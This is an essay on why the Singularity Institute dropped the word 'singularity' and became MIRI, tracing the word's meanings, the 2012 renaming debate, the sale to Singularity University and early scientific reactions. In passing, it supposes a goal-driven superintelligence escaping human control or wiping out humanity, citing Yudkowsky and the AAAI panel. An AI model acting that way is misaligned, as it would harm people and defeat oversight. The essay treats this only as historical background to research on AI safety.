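# Why AI Risk Organisations Stopped Calling Their Subject the Singularity

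## What did "the singularity" mean, and who used the word?

The technological singularity, often just "the singularity", is a supposed future turning point at which technology, above all artificial intelligence, transforms human life beyond recognition. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a model stops giving usable answers. The centre of a black hole is the usual example. Writers on the future have used the word since at least the 1980s, in different senses.

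The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had the word in its name from 2000 until January 2013. It is the oldest organisation devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. The groups that came to lead the field alongside it, mainly the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area, spoke instead of existential risk, superintelligence and beneficial AI. Only MIRI dropped the word, although the usual account is that AI risk organisations in general dropped it because it was embarrassing. MIRI was also contractually obliged to change its name, having agreed to do so when it sold its conference and brand in December 2012.

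### Three ideas under one name

The word had bothered people at the Institute for years by then. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), one of its founders, wrote *Three Major Singularity Schools* to separate three ideas that he thought people were mashing into "Singularity paste". He gave each idea a core claim, which a cautious reader might well accept, and a strong claim that goes much further.

He called the first idea accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because technology feeds on itself, so people are wrong to expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can say with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. The idea's best-known advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, and its best-known statement is his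 book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to a summary of the book by MIT Libraries (2011), Kurzweil expects the twenty-first century to bring some 20,000 years of progress at today's rate, about a thousand times what the twentieth century achieved. (These figures imply that the whole twentieth century achieved only about twenty years of progress at that rate.) He predicted that the human brain would be reverse engineered in 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045.

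Kurzweil set the date at 2045 because he expects the hardware produced by then to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found it unclear why a profound disruption should wait for that threshold, since the events he predicts for the early 2030s already look disruptive enough. He has kept the forecast, and *The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of his 2024 sequel, found him more confident than before.

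The event horizon idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. He developed the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, and he saw four ways it could happen: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Once such minds arrived, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He said that science-fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate, had already begun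 to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

Yudkowsky turned this into two claims. The core claim is that a future with smarter minds in it will differ in kind from anything familiar, and the strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all. The argument for the strong claim is an analogy with chess. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you have to play as well as Deep Blue, so to know what a superhuman mind will do, you would have to be superhuman. But the analogy supports a weaker conclusion, because a poor player who cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves can still predict quite confidently that it will win.

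The intelligence explosion was worked out as an argument before either of the others. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

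Yudkowsky counts himself in this school, and his strong version compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size, the total, counting the first, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The process then dies out after ten improvements if *k* is 0.9, or a hundred if *k* is 0.99. If *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and intelligence climbs until it meets physical constraints. Good's argument shows that a machine could improve on its own design, but not whether *k* is above or below 1, and much of the disagreement about the strong version is over that question. The discussion site LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009, broadly uses "singularity" in this sense.

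The three core claims support one another, and Vinge's paper uses all of them. He extrapolated hardware trends to get his dates, quoted Good on the runaway, and placed the wall after it. But the strong versions of the claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about 2099. On the strong event horizon view, the forecaster is trying to outguess a mind that nobody can outguess. On the strong intelligence explosion view, the curve is wrong, because progress should run much faster once the researchers think at the speed of transistors. Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress has the same problem, since more than half of the century it covers comes after his own singularity.

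The choice between these ideas matters in practice to anyone who worries about AI. A group that wants to make sure a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain) behaves well has to assume that something about its behaviour is predictable, which the strong event horizon idea rules out. And if progress follows smooth curves to a singularity in 2045, it is hard to see why the design of the first superintelligence should matter as much as it would in an intelligence explosion.

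Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word, but Vinge himself cited an earlier use. He quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. The earliest use that Vinge could find was therefore closer to accelerating change than to his own meaning.

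### The Singularity Institute and its change of mind

Yudkowsky founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, when he was twenty. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute's early tax forms gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders used "Friendly" to describe an AI whose goals are humane and stay humane as it rewrites itself.

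That wording suggests the organisation was concerned with safety from the start. But in a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI's chief executive wrote that the original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because the founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. The two accounts can probably be reconciled, since a charity completes its return for a given year after the year has ended, and by 2001 Yudkowsky's thinking had begun to change.

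The Institute's strategy changed in stages. Until 2000, Yudkowsky recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, the plan was to create any superintelligence by any method that looked as if it might work, and preferably by all methods at once. In June 2001 the Institute published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical document on how to design a mind with benevolent goals. It discussed whether a transhuman mind would be helpful or hostile, so danger was already a concern. But Yudkowsky says that he then treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan added to the old strategy, and that he still meant to start writing code as soon as the money came in. In July 2001 the Institute launched a project to develop Flare, a programming language for building such an AI.

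*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the break to late 2002. Yudkowsky had come to think of intelligence as an optimisation process, which steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Those outcomes depend on the goal it is given, and being good at steering does not make that goal a good one. He concluded that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He decided that he had to stop and admit that he did not know how to build AI safely. The Institute cancelled Flare in 2003 and, according to its chief executive, shifted its focus to the alignment problem (the problem of giving an AI the right goals) "around 2003".

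These are mostly recollections, and Yudkowsky warns in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is not sure of the order of events, or even the year. The 2001 documents show that the worry had begun by then. The plan to race ahead ended in 2002 or 2003, and the evidence does not allow a more exact date.

The Institute's public language lagged well behind. *The Singularity Institute*, an April note by the blogger Nicolas Nova (2004), copied the Institute's definition of the singularity, which said that humanity would soon create smarter-than-human intelligence and that models of the future would then break down, as physics does at the centre of a black hole. This is Vinge's event horizon, and the passage opened by presenting the singularity as a prospect, without alarm.

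Two years later Kip Werking, a reader of the longevity blog Fight Aging!, noticed the mismatch. In the comments under *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, he doubted that the Institute was as worried as it should be. Its advocacy director, Michael Anissimov, was baffled and replied that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Werking then quoted the Institute's website, which still gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", and asked why anyone who dreaded the event would hasten it. Tyler Emerson, the executive director, conceded that some of the site was four or five years out of date. Nearly seven years before the Institute was renamed, he suggested that its purpose might be clearer "if you replace "singularity" with "Friendly AI"". Werking answered that the quoted passages sounded just as eager with that change.

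From 2007 the formal purpose on the tax forms was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, and from 2010 it also included improving humanity's chance of surviving future technology.

### The Summit and the University

The event that set off this exchange was the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Emerson stressed that it was a Stanford event that the Institute co-sponsored, though MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a later page on the whole series, names the Institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as its founders. Admission was free, and the hall had around 1,800 seats. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted to a mailing list under the heading *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, carried Kurzweil's definition of the singularity as a period of extremely rapid change, along with his forecast that computers would pass the Turing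 test (passing for human in conversation) by 2029. An online listing, Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), gave prospective attendees a different definition, the point past which present models of the future stop giving reliable answers. The press release also described the Institute's main goal as ensuring "the creation of beneficial AI", nine years before the Future of Life Institute adopted that phrase.

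The Summit then ran every year until October 2012, alternating from 2009 between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. It had about 25 speakers each time and regularly drew more than 800 people. Some talks dealt with the Institute's own concerns, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's on AI and existential risks in 2006 and Yudkowsky's on the challenge of Friendly AI in 2007. Yudkowsky also presented his three schools at the 2007 Summit. Many other talks covered personal genomics, regenerative medicine, longevity or energy. Kurzweil appears on the programme of all seven Summits, Yudkowsky on five and Vinge on two. In a press release for the 2009 Summit, the Singularity Institute (2009) quoted Kurzweil calling the event the premier conference on the singularity, and described itself as studying the "benefits and risks" of advanced technologies.

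Singularity University was a separate organisation. According to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis got the idea while reading *The Singularity Is Near*. He, Kurzweil and several others launched the university in September 2008, and NASA (2009) announced the following February that it would open that June at its Ames Research Center in California. It offered a nine-week graduate programme for $25,000 and shorter courses for executives. One of its ten fields of study covered AI, robotics and cognitive computing, and others included energy, finance and medicine. Science|Business' *The Singularity University is launched with backing from NASA and Google* gave its mission as "Prepare humanity for accelerating technological change", which almost repeats Kurzweil's definition of the singularity.

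Many outsiders came to understand the word as accelerating change, the meaning promoted by a bestseller, a university and a yearly keynote. No one seems to have counted usages, so the evidence comes from individual cases. For example, the science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and explained years later, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that the interview had gone badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. Yudkowsky had by then spent years working on a different problem under the same name. On the front page of his website, he advises readers to "forget the word". He writes that the term had a much narrower meaning when the Institute began and has since picked up "unsavory connotations", and that the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's Law.

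## Why did the Singularity Institute give up its name?

The Singularity Institute gave up its name because it had promised to in the agreement that transferred the Singularity Summit to Singularity University. When Luke Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011, the Institute did research on AI, trained people in rational thinking and ran the Summit. He became executive director that November, and by the end of January 2013 the Institute had given up the training, the Summit and its name. It is less clear whether the Institute would have changed its name without the agreement, because its staff spent much of 2012 both doubting the name and promoting it.

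### Karnofsky's critique

On 11 May 2012 Holden Karnofsky posted an essay, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)", on LessWrong. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors, and he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. The essay was the most prominent outside criticism of the Institute in those years. Muehlhauser raised the question of the name less than six weeks later, so the essay may have prompted him to do so.

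Karnofsky objected mainly to the Institute's arguments. He thought a powerful AI built to pursue a goal would be extremely dangerous even if its designers had done their best to make the goal good, and he put the chance of disaster in that case above 90%. He thought the Institute had neglected a safer design, which he called a "tool". Such a system would work out the best plan and display it, as Google Maps displays a route, and leave people to decide whether to act on it. He also thought the Institute's picture of the future was too specific to be likely.

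The rest of the essay was about the organisation, and a LessWrong reader reposted that part for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. Karnofsky had read most of the Institute's publications and found no clear answer to his objections. He thought that if the Institute had argued its claims well, it should have won more impressive endorsements. He complained that the staff seemed to believe in their own superior rationality without having tested it, and that they spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. He was also bothered that the Institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget.

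Karnofsky did not list the name among the Institute's faults. He came closest when he discussed its endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers, but he had watched both men speak at Singularity Summits and got the impression that they disagreed with the Institute. Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation across the board, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky thought they might have given their support because of the Summit, or to encourage ambitious technology in general. Such disagreement is unsurprising when people who mean different things by "singularity" speak at the same event, but Karnofsky did not blame the word, and a new name would not have addressed any of his criticisms.

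Karnofsky complained about how the staff spent their time, and within a year the Institute had given up both the rationality training and the Summit. But the plan to move the training elsewhere dated from August 2011, nine months before he wrote. One reader of the repost remarked that Muehlhauser had agreed with most of the criticisms of the organisation before Karnofsky made them. The critique may have sped up the reorganisation, but no one seems to have linked it to the name at the time.

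### The request for other names

The Institute had recently asked LessWrong readers to name its rationality spin-off, in *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, and had adopted a reader's suggestion, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). On 19 June 2012 Muehlhauser asked readers to suggest names for the Institute itself, in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*.

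Muehlhauser described a potential supporter who had come across the Institute's old website and wondered whether its mission was something to care about. The supporter sent the Institute's short summary of its views to an AI researcher and asked whether the Institute was serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's exponential curves, which the summary did not mention. Muehlhauser concluded that the researcher had seen the word "singularity" and apparently read no further. He pointed out that the Institute's researchers mostly took no position on Moore's Law, and that an intelligence explosion does not depend on accelerating change.

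Muehlhauser also mentioned a friend in Britain who never used the word when discussing AI risk, because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's version of it "a bit mental". Muehlhauser worried about how many capable people the Institute might be losing this way. By his account, "singularity" used to mean an intelligence explosion, the arrival of superintelligence, or an event horizon, until Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller taught most people to think of accelerating change. The history is more complicated, as von Neumann's early remark shows, but Muehlhauser was probably right about what most people in 2012 took the word to mean.

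He offered four names he had come up with quickly. The Center for AI Safety and A.I. Impacts Research were plain descriptions, Beneficial Architectures Research was vaguer, and the I.J. Good Institute honoured the man who first argued for an intelligence explosion. He expected his readers to be as fond of the old name as he was, and told them that the idea of replacing it had come from someone else, whom he did not identify. He wrote that the Institute would "almost certainly" not change its name within the next year, but that it could start collecting and testing names.

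Many readers liked the idea. One knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the Institute out of hand because of its name. Another thought that a famous researcher or donor who agreed with everything the Institute did might still hesitate to be linked with the word "singularity" in its "current degraded form", and suggested choosing a name that donors and staff would be happy to mention at a dinner party. A third had noticed that explaining the different kinds of singularity did not help, because to people who associated the word with technology curves, the explanation sounded like a doctrinal squabble inside a sect.

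"Center for AI Safety" seems to have been the favourite, and several people said it described what the Institute actually did. "Beneficial Architectures Research" made readers think of earthquake-proof buildings and bridges. Some had never heard of I. J. Good, and one wondered whether "Good" was a pun. Several wanted to keep the Institute's own term, Friendly AI, but others warned that the public would picture androids designed as companions.

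The objections were better than the suggestions. One reader pointed out that the old name attracted people interested in Kurzweil's singularity, some of them clever and all of them comfortable with strange ideas about the future, who might then discover the Institute's real subject. He thought the brand was valuable and proposed that most of the staff leave to form a new group on AI risk while the Singularity Institute kept organising the Summit. Another reader liked this proposal but saw a problem, because the Summit brought in a lot of the Institute's revenue.

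Someone else asked whether there was any rigorous evidence that the Institute needed a new name, since it seemed to be considering an expensive and risky step "on the basis of mere anecdote". This reader also doubted Muehlhauser's interpretation of the anecdote. The first paragraph of the Institute's summary described an AI that "would snowball, creating a cascade of self-improvements", and a researcher who skimmed that sentence could easily have taken it for Kurzweil's idea. If so, the summary was at fault, and the Institute could have fixed the problem more cheaply with a better first paragraph and a line about safe AI under the logo. Muehlhauser's evidence isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right, because he heard the story second-hand and was guessing at what the researcher had read.

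The most hostile commenter argued that a strange name was useful to everyone else because it helped busy people quickly recognise a fringe organisation. The commenter thought an institute that did no work on the safety of self-driving cars, and planned none, would mislead people by calling itself a centre for AI safety. Another reader disliked the commenter's tone but thought the argument had some merit, because an organisation that adopts a more euphemistic name looks suspicious, and because most people took "AI" to mean the ordinary software of the day. A different critic said the Institute should worry more about its advisers than its name, since two of them were trying to build the kind of general AI that the Institute considered dangerous.

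At least one reader thought better of the Institute because they had confused Yudkowsky with Kurzweil, who was known partly for software that reads printed text.

### A new website at singularity.org

While the discussion was going on, the Institute tied itself more closely to the word by moving its website from singinst.org to singularity.org. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, May 2012* (2012) records that staff were still working on a new main website in mid-June 2012. According to Timelines, the old address began redirecting to the new one sometime between 16 and 28 June, within days of Muehlhauser's post. The Institute had bought singularity.org from its previous owner and had controlled it since about July 2011, but until June 2012 had used it only to send visitors to the old site.

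The Institute proudly announced the launch in its July 2012 newsletter, crediting Michael Anissimov, by then media director, and many others with the work. MIRI keeps the newsletter on its website, with most mentions of the old name replaced by the new one (MIRI, 2012). In it, the Institute asked donors to support "our work toward a positive Singularity", promised an ebook called *Facing the Singularity*, and looked forward to concentrating on "Singularity research and outreach" once CFAR left. The summer fundraiser, which aimed to raise up to $300,000, would partly fund that year's Summit, with Kurzweil and Vinge among the speakers.

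The new site also had a page of short articles on emerging technologies, such as regenerative medicine and a brain-computer interface developed at Berkeley. Singularity University taught similar subjects, so a visitor could reasonably have thought that the Institute did the same kind of work as Kurzweil. The Institute arguably caused some of the confusion that Muehlhauser was complaining about.

The organisation would hardly have gone to this trouble if it had expected to rename itself soon, so he was probably sincere when he told readers that nothing would happen within a year.

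### The sale

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit and would also acquire the Singularity Institute brand, including the singularity.org domain. The Institute would continue "under a new brand to be determined" and help produce the Summit in some later years. Both sides announced only the outline of the agreement, without a price.

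"The meaning of the word 'Singularity' has broadened," Muehlhauser said in the press release, since the Institute began in 2000 as a place to study self-improving AI. He said the Institute would change its name to prevent future confusion between the two organisations. In June he had been blunter, telling LessWrong readers that most people now understood the word in Kurzweil's sense, which some of them considered a bit mad. That would have been awkward to repeat in a press release that named Kurzweil as co-founder and chancellor of the buyer, so "broadened" seems to be a diplomatic version of what he had written in June.

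Muehlhauser's June post had dealt only with the confusion between two ideas, as in his story about the AI researcher. The sale agreement was meant to stop people confusing two organisations, the Singularity Institute and Singularity University. Both were in the San Francisco Bay Area, both were associated with Kurzweil, and both were usually called "Singularity". A commenter in June had noticed that people around Singularity University said "I was at Singularity" when they meant the university. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the Institute who wrote *The Singularity Wars* (2013) to explain the various groups to newcomers, had heard graduates say the same.

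Fox thought that the university and the Institute had almost nothing in common except the word. Even by Kurzweil's definition, he argued, the university had little to do with the singularity, because it taught people about the next generation of technology and spent little time on the transformation that Kurzweil expected around the 2040s. He thought that the Summit had always suited the university better, since its speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. A commenter agreed, and had found it bizarre that the Institute gave so much stage time to people who did not share its views. (Muehlhauser, or someone else who knew the Institute well, suggested in the comments that the university's staff would reject Fox's account of them: helping people to contribute to accelerating change was, in Kurzweil's sense, singularity work.)

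Fox had expected a quarrel over the word and was delighted that the university paid for it instead. "Coase rules!" he wrote, referring to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if two parties can bargain easily over a right, it will end up with whichever of them values it more, no matter who held it first. The word was worth more to a school that taught accelerating technologies than to an institute that kept having to explain that it meant something else by it. The university also planned to expand the Singularity Summit around its own fields of study, which would have been awkward if a separate Singularity Institute had gone on using the name.

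Most of the money went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than daily operations, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Muehlhauser wrote there that the month marked the biggest shift in the Institute's work since it founded the Summit. He thought it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", because the Institute had spent twelve years concentrating on building a movement and now had enough supporters to find researchers among them, if it could afford to pay them.

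The Institute had started on this plan before either side announced the sale, so he was not inventing it to make the sale look better. In November it had invited four people to its Berkeley office to spend a week on a mathematical problem connected with Friendly AI, partly to find out how large such a team should be. The four came away with results they considered worth one to three papers. The sale gave the Institute money to continue, but it lost its largest public event and the name under which it had held the event.

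### The choice of "MIRI"

The Institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 30 January 2013, eight weeks after it sold the Summit to Singularity University. According to the announcement, the Institute had agreed at the time of the sale to rename itself so that people would not confuse the two organisations.

The new name gave little idea of what the organisation did, and market research had persuaded staff that this was "a feature, not a bug". Researchers had told them that it could feel awkward to work for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that a name should be general because an organisation's activities can change. MIRI cited university departments and independent research centres as models, including the Stanford AI Laboratory, the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study. It added that "MIRI" was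 easy to spell and pronounce and reflected a shift towards technical research.

MIRI did not publish the research, so it is not known how many people it asked or what it asked them. Judging by the description, it asked what sort of name the Institute should take. The sceptical reader had raised a different question in June, whether the old name was really driving people away, but by January the answer no longer mattered.

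The argument for a general name also counts against "Center for AI Safety", the favourite from June, because it states both a subject and a position on it. Some readers had already argued this way. One asked people to imagine that GiveWell had called itself GiveToMalariaCauses. Another wanted a name that suggested advanced technical research and some prestige, perhaps a university connection, and gave the Institute for Advanced Study as an example.

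Fox also liked the new name because it avoided "artificial intelligence". He recalled that the phrase had been taboo in the software industry since the field lost much of its funding and credibility around 1990. At Unicorn, a software start-up where he had worked, the staff did not use it even among themselves, although one founder had a doctorate in computer science and another had a master's degree in AI. With "machine intelligence", he wrote, the Institute had got rid of two taboo words at once. But he wondered whether the name was too broad. It would have suited any AI laboratory, including one trying to build machine intelligence as fast as possible, whereas the Institute's purpose was to make an intelligence explosion go well.

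Nothing in the announcement suggests embarrassment. MIRI wrote that staff and supporters had positive associations with the old name and that any new one would feel strange for a time. But it had just sold the old name to another organisation and still expected to help with the Summit, so it had good reason to be tactful. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that the embarrassment had gone away. Muehlhauser's post from June is better evidence of what the staff thought, because he wrote it for friends and before there was a buyer.

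MIRI could not get the address miri.org, so it moved to intelligence.org during February. Muehlhauser explained in MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) that the new site's design reflected the shift from "movement-building" to technical research, and the home page now featured the Institute's research and research advisers prominently. The Institute had used singularity.org as its main address for about eight months. From March to at least early July that address redirected visitors to intelligence.org, and by August Singularity University was running its own site at the old address.

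The ebook *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* came out on 1 February 2013, two days after the announcement. The July newsletter had promised it under the title *Facing the Singularity*. Public descriptions of the agreement mention the Institute's name, brand and domain but not its books. The Institute may have thought the old title too close to the brand it had sold. The new title is also more accurate, since Muehlhauser had told readers in June that the Institute used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. MIRI did not remove the word everywhere, though. Several of its researchers wrote chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic collection that Springer published in April.

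Some people lost their jobs because of the change. Anissimov, who had defended the Institute on a longevity blog in 2006 and led the work on the singularity.org site, left in January. MIRI's *March Newsletter* attributed his departure to the sale of the Summit and to major changes in the Institute's public communications. In April an executive assistant hired the previous summer also left, because a research organisation had different needs.

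### The strategy of 2013

MIRI (2013) explained those changes in a strategy post on 13 April 2013. It had narrowed its work from three activities to one, research. After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, it had decided to put much less effort into public outreach and to focus its research on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

MIRI gave two reasons for cutting outreach. First, it could not tell whether more outreach would do much good. Second, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had recently increased its efforts to explain the subject, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was starting to do so. MIRI said both had "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match", and gave as an example the press coverage that the Cambridge centre received in November 2012, before it had any funding.

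While the Institute was building a movement, it needed a word that would draw crowds, and "singularity" had filled a hall every year since 2006. By the spring of 2013, it had decided that Oxford and Cambridge could address the public more effectively. Its own most important audience was now a small number of mathematicians, and the word would put them off.

MIRI also chose its research with mathematicians in mind. It divided the problems of Friendly AI into philosophical ones, which nobody yet knew how to state precisely, and mathematical ones, which people could write down. Its philosophical example was how to work out what people would want if they reflected more fully. Its mathematical example was the "Löbian obstacle", named after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, a formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so an AI that relied on one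 would have trouble showing that it could trust a new version of itself that reasoned by the same rules.

It was hard to get academics to take up research on strategy, such as how AI would develop and what people should do about it. MIRI thought this was because such work was interdisciplinary and speculative and rested on assumptions that other researchers might not share. One of these was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. A mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a precisely stated mathematical problem and work on it for its own sake, without having to share such assumptions or think the problem important to society.

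MIRI had recently done work that mathematicians could discuss without believing in a singularity or even having an opinion about AI. The November workshop dealt with Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence amounting to "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. The four participants got around this by having the system assign probabilities to sentences instead of labelling them true or false. When MIRI posted a draft, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, commented within hours, and several other professional mathematicians joined in.

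The workshops were also cheap, at about $5,000 each, and MIRI planned several more that year. It decided to test ideas through small workshops before hiring many researchers. So the mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists Muehlhauser had been hoping to recruit in December would mostly be MIRI's guests at first, and a name they could put on a CV without embarrassment would have had some value.

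### Would the name have changed without a buyer?

The agreement with Singularity University explains the timing. Without it, the Institute would have had no reason to drop in January a name it had put on a new website in June, or to choose a replacement in eight weeks. The agreement did not determine the new name and, as far as anyone has said publicly, did not stop the Institute's researchers from writing about the singularity.

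The Institute voluntarily agreed to give up the name for money, along with a conference that it no longer wanted to run alone. Six months earlier, Muehlhauser had told readers that the name might be keeping away many of the people the Institute most wanted to reach, and this concern probably made it willing to accept a lower price. The contract and the Institute's own dissatisfaction both explain the change, although people who argue over whether it "really" changed its name out of embarrassment treat them as competing explanations. The staff were willing to accept the term giving up the name because they already had doubts about it, and the contract then got them to act.

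The sale also answered the best objections from June. Readers had warned that the Institute would be throwing away a valuable brand, but it had now sold that brand. They had also warned about the Summit's revenue, but the Summit now belonged to someone else. Their objection that the Institute lacked evidence the name did harm no longer mattered, because the Institute didn't need that evidence to justify the change.

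If Singularity University had not made an offer, the Institute would probably have kept its old name until at least the middle of 2013, and quite possibly for some years after that. Muehlhauser had said as much, and the Institute's behaviour that summer supports this. It would still have been running the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that paid part of its bills, and it is hard to see how it could have dropped the word from its own name while selling tickets under it. There was also no agreed alternative, and the readers' favourite would have failed the test that the Institute later set in its own market research.

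The Institute might eventually have changed its name even without the sale, because it had already begun to turn to research. It had been planning since 2011 to move the rationality training elsewhere, and the November workshop had gone well. While trying to hire mathematicians, it would have kept meeting people like the researcher in Muehlhauser's story, and Singularity University would have remained famous. But the sale paid for part of the turn to research, and giving up the Summit was a large part of the cut in outreach, so both changes might have been slower without a buyer. A new name by the middle of the decade still seems more likely than not, but the evidence is a handful of anecdotes, a director's stated worry and a strategy that the sale helped to bring about.

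## How did scientists react to the word?

By June 2012, when Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers for other names, scientists had been criticising the singularity in print for at least four years. Their published criticism is better evidence of the word's standing than the anecdotes he and his readers exchanged. Few objected to the word itself. Some attacked Kurzweil's way of forecasting, some doubted that a machine could improve itself in a runaway process, and some disliked what they saw as a religion for engineers. A new name could distance the Institute from Kurzweil and the religious tone, but it could not answer the doubts about runaway self-improvement.

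### The panel of 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the most prominent professional body in the field, came closest to an official verdict. According to Khatchadourian's New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), the association had given almost no thought to the social effects of AI until it elected Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, as president in 2007. Horvitz had known I. J. Good and remembered him as a funny man who called many of his own ideas "partly baked", but now he saw people outside the field studying Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines like a Bible. He thought AI researchers should look into such scenarios even if they considered them crazy, in case there was something they could do in advance.

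Horvitz set up a panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five members, including the two chairs. Among them were Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Oren Etzioni and Sebastian Thrun. Kurzweil and Vinge were not on the list, nor was anyone from the Singularity Institute.

The panel split into three groups. One, led by David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, considered the pace of AI and the fear of losing control of it. Another dealt with nearer-term problems, such as privacy and criminals who might use AI to write better computer viruses. The third considered law and ethics, including who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and how people might react to machines that fake emotions. After several months of email and telephone calls, the members met in late February 2009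 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), the panel's chairs, published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that August. They wrote that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on extreme outcomes, either utopia or catastrophe. They named Kurzweil "and others", who spoke of a coming technological singularity, as examples of the utopian view, and cited popular novels and films about robots that escape human control as examples of the catastrophic one. The Institute fitted neither description, because it warned of a danger as grave as any in the films but took its name from the word they had associated with utopia.

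Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel's members felt "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a "coming singularity", and about any large-scale loss of control. They listed the explosion and the singularity separately, which makes it harder to blame the word "singularity" for the skepticism. The Institute's new ebook title of 2013 referred to the intelligence explosion instead, but the panel had already expressed doubts about that idea under that name.

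The chairs gave hardly any reasons for the doubt. They recommended that scientists tell the public why they were so comfortable, but did not explain it themselves. The nearest thing to a reason in their report is a comparison with the 1975 meeting. The biologists had met during a moratorium on fast-moving experiments, whereas AI researchers were openly somewhat disappointed with their own progress. But some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and the group agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile. The Institute could have supported both proposals.

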